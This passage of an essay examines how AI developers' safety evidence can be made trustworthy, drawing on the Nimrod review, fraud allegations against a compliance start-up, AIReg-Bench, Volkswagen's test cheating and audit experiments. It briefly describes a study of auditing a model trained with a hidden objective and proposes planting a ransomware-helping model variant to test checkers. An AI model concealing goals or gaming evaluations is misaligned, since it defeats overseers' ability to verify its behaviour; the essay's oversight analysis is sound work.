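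One reply from defenders of safety cases is that Haddon-Cave, who knew the worst example in more detail than almost anyone, wanted to keep them. His review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" and making them short, easy to understand and written mainly by the organisation that runs the equipment. The new name matters because a team asked for a risk case has failed if it finds no risks.

Defenders also point out that checklists don't remove the bias. Someone who has to tick 71 boxes wants to tick them as much as a safety-case writer wants to finish the argument, and the checklist doesn't show why 71 ticks should make an aircraft safe. A safety case can also include the opposing view. In eliminative argumentation, a method John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list the reasons a claim might be false and gain confidence only as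 they rule them out.

These replies are a better defense of the format than of common practice, because a team in a hurry can invent weak doubts and dismiss them in an hour. Leveson's criticism is about who does the work and how their success is judged, and a format can't determine either. For Wren 2, Halden could keep its safety case but assign two people to look for flaws in it, and judge their work by what they find.

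### The allegations against Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines their security controls. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software to speed up the process. On 18 March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to work for a former client, accused the company of fraud, alleging in *Delve* (2026) that it supplied customers with invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions before any auditor had reviewed anything.

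The post describes Delve's product as full of pre-filled forms. Customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, three "security incidents" for a simulation, and the same ten risks for every company. They could also publish a web page about their security on the first day, before doing any work. DeepDelver's own page listed data-recovery simulations and a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) that the company had never done. A built-in AI assistant flagged the author's evidence as insufficient more than half the time, but this apparently had no effect on the outcome.

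The low price was also a warning sign. DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000 but came down to $6,000, which included a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid for only $30 an hour.

Delve denies the allegations. In its first response, reported by The American Bazaar, it said it was an automation platform that gives auditors access to customers' information and does not issue compliance reports. Customers could choose their own auditor or one from Delve's network. "We have never signed an audit report," the company wrote, according to Infinity Compliance (2026). On 3 April its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

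The statement about signatures doesn't rebut the main charge, because a company could truthfully say it never signed a report and still have written the conclusions that someone else signed. DeepDelver, however, is anonymous and had a dispute with the company. The account of what a customer saw is first-hand, but the claims about auditors rest largely on leaked drafts.

Soon after the allegations, Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". According to Gazetteer SF's *Doomsday for Delve*, a reporter contacted all 11 clients that the post named, and none of the handful that replied defended Delve. ComplianceHub lists Delve as a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which recruits people to help train AI models. None of this proves the allegations, since companies leave a supplier in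 trouble for many reasons and being sued doesn't establish wrongdoing.

The customers have the most to lose if the allegations are true. Some handle health records, and IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says the companies that relied on the certificates may be legally liable. AI developers could be among those misled, because a cloud provider's SOC 2 report may be all they know about the security of the servers that hold their model weights.

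### What the accountants' own body asks for

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 examinations. In February 2026, before the Delve story broke, members of its SOC 2 working group warned about automated platforms in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. They objected to vendors that promise a report within weeks or even hours, then pass the work to small firms that sign large numbers of reports. One member said that any five reports from such a firm can be identical apart from the client's logo. The members didn't object to the tools themselves, since an accountant who can pull settings straight from a client's systems no longer needs dozens of screenshots.

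American accounting firms must let other accountants review their work, and according to a May 2026 alert, reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough for these reviews. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select about five examinations led by different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the firm didn't design them for each client, and the examinations fail to meet professional standards.

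The AICPA also wants auditors to keep control of their own work. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) describes contracts that can threaten that control, for example by letting a tool vendor set the audit fee, impose a deadline, sit in on discussions with the client or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who can't remove a serious threat of this kind has to turn the work down.

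These requirements are sensible, but they apply late in the process. Peer reviewers see a sample of a firm's work after customers have relied on it, and a program could soon vary the wording of each report enough to pass a comparison of five reports.

### Convincing documents for systems that don't exist

*AIReg-Bench* shows how cheap that variation has become. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model chosen partly for its price, to write 120 extracts of technical documentation for invented AI systems. Three people with legal training rated each extract on how plausible it was as something a large European company might give its auditors. The median rating was 4 out of 5.

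The same readers also judged whether each system complied with an article of the EU AI Act. The systems did not exist, but the readers gave the top score, a very high probability of compliance, in 111 of 360 ratings. Those scores were reasonable because the readers had to judge each system from its description.

Automated assessors have the same weakness. The best of ten language models came within one point of the median human score on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. A regulator could probably use such a model effectively to find gaps in a company's documents, but a model's agreement with lawyers about a document doesn't show whether anybody did the work it describes. Some models were also too generous, and one scored more than half of the extracts above the human median.

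Readers in the experiment judged whether the documents were plausible and compliant, so it didn't test whether auditors can spot invented ones. An auditor could ask for the logs, run the software or interview an engineer, and audits now depend mostly on those steps.

### Letting someone else choose the tests

A developer that knows the test in advance can prepare for it, honestly or dishonestly. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution during it, so the results were accurate only for laboratory conditions. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads, and one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

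This is good evidence for letting outsiders choose the tests, especially conditions the maker didn't expect. Halden could ask an outside group to write new malware prompts for each release and keep them secret until the run. This would make it harder for Halden to optimise for a good record or measure only what it finds convenient. But the outsiders need to understand the product, because a group that knows only chat models may write 1,000 ingenious prompts and never think to test Wren 2 connected to a customer's own tools.

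### Opening raw records at random

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken tested how audits affected more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. Some villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads and estimated the cost of the materials. The share of spending that had gone missing was eight percentage points lower in the villages that expected an audit. The accounts alone wouldn't have shown this difference, because people who steal materials can also falsify the receipts.

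But random selection can be worse than inspectors' judgment at finding serious problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with a pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, that doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that these factories complied only slightly more often. The regulator's inspectors had been better than chance at finding the worst polluters.

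Halden's outside reviewer should therefore check some records at random and others because they look odd, such as a test that finished in half its usual time. If 1 per cent of 8,000 evaluation records are false, a reviewer who opens 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one. Adding odd-looking records can improve those odds. The random checks are still useful because nobody at Halden can predict which records the reviewer will open.

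### Planting faults to see who notices

Planted faults test the checkers instead of the product. They help most when real faults are rare, because people who seldom find anything get worse at looking. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

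Programmers do something similar when they plant small errors in code and count how many their tests catch. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (René Just and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real bugs. Tests that caught more planted errors also tended to catch more real bugs, but for about a quarter of the real bugs, none of the usual planted errors was a good substitute.

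AI developers can plant a fault in the model itself. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams and one fault are too few to estimate a general success rate, but the result suggests that auditors with access to the weights and training data can find things that others miss.

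Halden could slip a version of Wren 2 trained to help with ransomware into its pipeline once a quarter, on a server that no customer can reach. If that version passed, Halden would learn more about its safety process than from another year of genuine passes.

### Separating the builder from the checker

The best evidence on separation comes from another experiment in Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that auditors under the old arrangement found 7 per cent of factories over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new arrangement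 were 80 per cent less likely to wrongly report that a factory complied, and their more accurate records led factories to reduce their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. But the old auditors were already separate companies, and that had not been enough. It was not enough for the Nimrod either, where QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE Systems. The important factors seem to be who chooses the checker, who pays, and whether anyone reviews the checker's work. After the Review, Britain also created a separate Military Aviation Authority, which the MAA External Audit Panel describes as an independent and autonomous regulator for air safety in defence.

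An AI developer that hires its own evaluators, sets their deadline and decides whether to invite them back resembles a factory under the old arrangement. A regulator or an industry fund could assign and pay the evaluators instead. Few people have the necessary skills, and developers employ many of them, so assigning evaluators at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat.

### Publishing the checks that failed

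A reader who sees only successful checks can't tell how many others there were. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues examined this problem in 74 antidepressant studies that drug companies had registered with the US medicines regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and did not publish the remaining 22. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the studies had succeeded, but the regulator judged only 51 per cent positive.

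Turner and colleagues could do this calculation because the companies were required to register their studies beforehand. Halden could similarly publish a list of its planned evaluations before training ends, then report an outcome for each one, including the runs that crashed.

Publishing the results of safety checks can discourage people from looking for problems. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that doctors and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding the sickest patients, who did worse as a result. A developer judged by its number of failed checks would similarly benefit from running easier ones. Customers and regulators should therefore expect some failures from every developer and be suspicious of a list without any. If the details of a failed check would show people how to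 attack a product, the developer can give them to a regulator and publish only that the check failed.

None of these five measures reliably finds a danger that nobody has imagined. Independent testers come closest, because they at least imagine different things.

### Does record-keeping take time from safety work?

The last of the four premises was that producing evidence doesn't take effort away from searching for hazards. The Nimrod case counts against it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that one safety case diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety, and that consultancy fees for a second safety case were more than £3 million.

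Automation would not necessarily have given back the time people spent writing those documents by hand, though its supporters would argue that it would. Hospitals moved from paper to electronic records partly to become more efficient, yet Christine Sinsky and colleagues found in 2016 that American doctors spent nearly two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients. Once records are easy to store, insurers, managers and lawyers ask for more of them.

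Newer tools reverse some of this. In a 2025 trial with 238 doctors in California, one AI program that drafts notes from conversations with patients cut the time spent on each note by about 10 per cent, while another made no clear difference. Today's programs are probably better. But saving time is only the first step, because someone then has to decide how the doctor uses it.

Halden could easily use the time its pipeline saves to release more models instead of doing more safety work. Without the pipeline, nine releases a year take 360 working days of evidence work. With it, they take 225 days, plus 60 days to automate new tests, which leaves 75 days free. Halden could use those days to search for hazards that nobody has listed. If it instead kept the total at 360 days and released 12 models a year, it would have no additional time for that search, even though it would have three more models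 to examine.

Competition pushes towards the second choice. David Robinson complained that OpenAI's staff were too busy sprinting to consider big changes, and a company in that position will probably spend any time it saves on the next sprint. Filling in the forms automatically won't make a reviewer with 200 approvals a day more thoughtful.

Automation therefore does not always free time for safety work. In Halden's case it would, but only if managers reserve that time before anyone else claims it. They could assign 60 of the 75 days to named people at the start of the year and give the list to the board. They could also track how many new hazards those people add to the register. If six months pass without a new one, either Wren 2 has become unusually well understood or those people are busy with other work.
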